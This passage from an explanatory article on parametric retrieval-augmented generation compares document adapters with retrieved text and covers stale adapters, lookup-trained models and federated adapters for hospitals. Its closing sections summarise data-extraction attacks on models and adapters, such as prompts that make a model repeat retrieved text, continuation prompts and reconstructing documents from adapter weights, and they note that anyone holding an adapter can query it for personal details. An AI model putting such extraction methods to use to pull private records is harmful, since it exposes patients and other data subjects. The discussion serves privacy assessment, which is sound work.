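| Qwen 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 7B, HotpotQA | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

For the two small models, document adapters added 9.3 points on average and the general adapter added 8.7. For the 7-billion-parameter model, document adapters added 10.2 points and the general adapter added 1.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from knowledge of the documents, which fits the results for the largest model but not for the smaller ones.

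The news test had no such control, so the 7.3 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained there could come from either source. Some other results favour practice as the explanation. The hypernetwork's adapters were nearly identical for unrelated articles, yet they raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 5.5 points, compared with 6.3 for trained adapters. With Llama, they added only 2.2 points, compared with 7.0. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the retrieved passages with random, irrelevant ones, both in the prompt and in the adapters, the combination still beat text alone.

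The swapping experiment by Pulici and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that adapters help through practice. When Llama-3.1-8B had the right article in its prompt, adapters for the wrong articles still brought most of the gain. But the general adapter had only a small effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, so model size alone doesn't determine how much of the gain comes from practice. Repeating the news test with adapters for the wrong articles would show how much of the 7.3 points depends on the documents.

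The training format may explain this. Each practice question follows a rewritten passage, so the adapter learns to find answers in text, which helps only when the model has the passage in its prompt.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports that adapters for unrelated passages resemble one another, as would be expected if practice is a large part of what every adapter learns. When the researchers penalised overlap with the shared task adapter described earlier, adapters for related passages were easier to distinguish from the rest. Performance also generally varied less as the number of retrieved documents rose from 1 to 10, though ordinary RAG remained competitive in some tests.

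For a company with a small model, the cheapest option may therefore be to combine retrieved text with one general adapter. If the company trains the adapter on material other than the handbook, the adapter won't contain the return period, so it can't become outdated when the handbook changes.

### Keeping the two copies in agreement

If someone changes "30 days" to "60 days" in the text, but retraining the adapter fails or is delayed until a nightly run, the prompt will contain "60 days" while the adapter still biases the model towards "30 days".

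Using the scores from the earlier example, suppose the base model favours "30" by 3 points, the new passage shifts it 4 points towards "60", and an adapter shifts it 2 points towards whichever number it was trained on. If the effects add up, the results are:

| Model has | Lead of "60" |
|---|---|
| Neither copy | −3 |
| New text | 1 |
| New text and new adapter | 3 |
| New text and old adapter | −1 |

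In the last case, the old adapter makes the model answer "30 days" when it would have answered correctly without the adapter. The model can cite only the new passage. A customer who opens the passage will see that the answer is wrong, but the citation won't show that the adapter caused the error. If the passage influenced the model slightly more, the model would answer "60 days" with a correct citation, and nobody would notice the old adapter until a search failed to retrieve the passage.

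These numbers are invented, and the experiments on combined systems don't show how often this would happen. In their conflict test, Tang and colleagues put the same altered passage in the prompt and the adapter, so the two copies always agreed. Su and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also used the same passages for both. A direct test would be to train adapters on the original passages and put the altered ones in the prompt.

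Models tend to ignore text that contradicts what they have learned, according to the research that *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reviews, and one study found that they ignore it more often the further it departs from that knowledge. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), all but one of the models lost accuracy when a passage contradicted common knowledge, for example by stating that black coffee has milk. The largest drop was about 17 points, and the models also became worse at identifying the evidence for their answers. These tests used text that contradicted the base model, but an outdated adapter could cause a similar conflict, even for a fact that the base model had never learned.

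Zhu and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that errors in adapters are harder to correct through the prompt than errors in retrieved text, because the model may ignore an unhelpful passage but can't ignore a change to its weights. Their argument is still a good reason to prevent outdated adapters from loading.

An operator can avoid using outdated adapters by storing a hash of the source passage with each adapter. When a question arrives, the system compares the stored hash with the hash of the current passage and loads the adapter only if they match. Otherwise, it answers from the text alone. A system that generates adapters on demand needs this check only if it stores them.

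Combining adapters with retrieved text keeps most of the practical drawbacks of adapters. Tang and colleagues rate the combination as hard to update, hard to interpret and tied to one model, with very high storage needs. It also loses the adapters' speed advantage, because the model still has to read the retrieved passages.

### Giving each copy different knowledge

The operator can reduce this work by making adapters only for documents that people read often. According to figures cited by Su and colleagues, 96.55% of web pages in Google's search results get no visits from Google, 1.94% get one to ten a month, and the remaining 1.5% get more. If requests for Wikipedia passages followed the same pattern, adapters for the most-read 1.5% would take about 2.3 TB instead of 149 TB. With so few adapters, the operator could also train each one on far more examples.

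However, visits to web pages may be a poor guide to the questions customers ask. A popular passage, such as a list of sale prices, can also change often, so the number of times people use it between revisions matters more than its popularity. If the passage stays in the prompt, its adapter is worth having only if it improves the answers enough.

The company could instead put stable knowledge in the weights and keep changing facts in the corpus. Separating them is harder than sorting whole documents, because one sentence can contain both. In "Customers may return unused goods within 60 days", the general rule may last for decades while the number changes next year. The company could train an adapter on "Customers may return unused goods within the period in the returns table" and keep the table as text. An outdated adapter would then still direct the model to the table for the current number.

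### Models trained to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, made this division within sentences and built it into the model's original training. (They later renamed the models "limited memory language models".) They separate general from specific knowledge, not stable from changing knowledge. Napoleon's date of birth will never change, but it is specific to him, so it goes into a database. That people have a mother and a birthplace is general and stays in the weights. The method works like this:

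1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "shop, return period, 60 days". Smaller models learn from these examples and mark the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The resulting database holds 54.6 million facts.
2. A new model trains on the same text with a database lookup inserted before each value. It learns to write the lookup but not to predict the value.
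3. When the finished model writes a lookup, software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value. The model then continues writing.

In the second step, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t\notin V}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\ \theta)$$

where V is the set of positions that hold values from the database. The model sees "60 days" in its training text, but the loss never rewards it for predicting those words.

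Zhao and colleagues compared a 382-million-parameter model with one trained in the ordinary way on the same text. FActScore is the percentage of facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a sentence that is missing a fact.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained to look facts up | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

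With its database, the small model came close on FActScore to Llama-2-7B, which scored 34.0 and has about 18 times as many parameters. The last row also tests whether the facts stayed out of the weights. The drop on T-REx suggests that many did, but the score was still 38.5%. Some of the missing words are easy to guess, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the model. The FActScore results are weak evidence on this question, because the ordinary model had learned so few facts that there was hardly anything to remove.

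Retrieved text was sometimes more useful than the database. In a comparison using 355-million-parameter GPT-2 models, ordinary RAG scored 75.8% on T-REx and the lookup model scored 58.7%, but the lookup model did better on FActScore, with 23.9 to RAG's 20.1. The comparison isn't entirely fair to RAG, because its baseline scores match those of OpenAI's released GPT-2, which didn't have the same training on Wikipedia.

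The database makes corrections and deletions easy. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with facts about 200 invented authors, removing the entries for 5% of them. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on the deleted facts, and the deletion did not affect the model's general abilities. But a rule with conditions, such as "60 days for members, unless the goods were on sale", doesn't fit easily into an entity, a relation and a value. Zhao and colleagues recommend RAG for such rules and note that an operator can use both RAG and the database.

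*KARLA* (2026) trains a model to look up facts in an existing knowledge base, which is closer to the situation of a company that already has a database. The paper cites an estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or roughly 2 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that lookup beats memorisation given that limit.

*Search From the Start* (2026) trains a model, QueryLM, to search from the beginning of its training. To test whether it follows what it finds, the researchers took 1,000 facts from its training documents and gave it evidence for either the true value or a plausible false one. They conclude that QueryLM relies more strongly on retrieved evidence. This would help when a handbook changes after training, but such a model may also be more likely to follow an outdated passage.

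### Sending adapters when the text can't be shared

Several hospitals may want one model to draw on all their patient records but not be allowed to send those records to one another. Ordinary RAG would have to copy passages into the prompt on a central server. In *FedMosaic* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each hospital sends adapters instead.

Sending one adapter per document would be slow, and averaging many of them lowers accuracy. Each hospital therefore groups similar documents, usually five to ten at most, and trains one adapter for each group. It then trains a mask for every document, a list of zeros and ones that switches rows of the adapter's matrix A off or on. When a question arrives, the hospitals search their own records and send the server relevance scores and masks. The server picks documents with high scores whose masks overlap little, requests their adapters and merges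 them:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i w_i\,(m_i\circ A_i)\,B_i^{\top}$$

Here $m_i$ is the mask, ∘ means multiplying the rows of $A_i$ by the mask, and $w_i$ is the document's share of the total relevance. Liang and colleagues report that this design cuts storage by 79% to 86% and the data sent per question by 91%.

With Llama-3-8B, FedMosaic's F1 averaged 0.40 over the four question types in 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 0.14 for plain Parametric RAG and 0.38 for a method that trains one adapter shared by all the organisations. FedMosaic also beat the text-based systems, but according to the paper's appendix, the organisations in those systems sent the server only candidate answers. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when the server can't read the passages.

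The arrangement makes answers harder to trace. The server can log which hospital and which document's mask contributed to an answer, but it has no passage to cite, so a doctor who doubts the answer has to ask the hospital to open the record. Even that record may not be the source, because up to ten documents share an adapter and a mask can leave active some rows that hold facts from the others. Sharing also means that to delete one patient's record exactly, the hospital has to retrain the whole group's adapter.

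It's also uncertain how well adapters protect the text. Liang and colleagues tried to extract private information from 300 samples. Prompts designed to make a model repeat its retrieved text extracted nothing from FedMosaic, because its prompt contains no retrieved text. But when they gave the model the beginning of a document to continue, they extracted 63% as much of the targeted information as they did from a text-based system. Part of the protection came from the rewriting step, which can leave out details such as email addresses. A hospital could remove the same details from text, but the anonymisation methods Liang and colleagues tested cut F1 by about half.

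Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct documents from the adapters that their hypernetwork generates. They trained a model on nearly 30,000 document-adapter pairs and tested it on 100 others. The model recovered at most 9% of the two-word sequences in the documents, and even one of the best reconstructions had the names and dates wrong. They conclude that recovering the original text is extremely difficult.

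But an attacker doesn't need the original text. Anyone with the base model and the adapter can load both and ask, "Who handles disputed returns?" If the adapter works as intended, the model will answer "Maria Keller". Neither group reports an attack that simply asks such questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and accuracy, since an adapter that loses details protects them but can't answer questions about them. An adapter that reveals personal details probably counts as personal data under the EDPB's opinion, so a hospital that is barred from sharing its records may also be barred from sharing adapters made from them.
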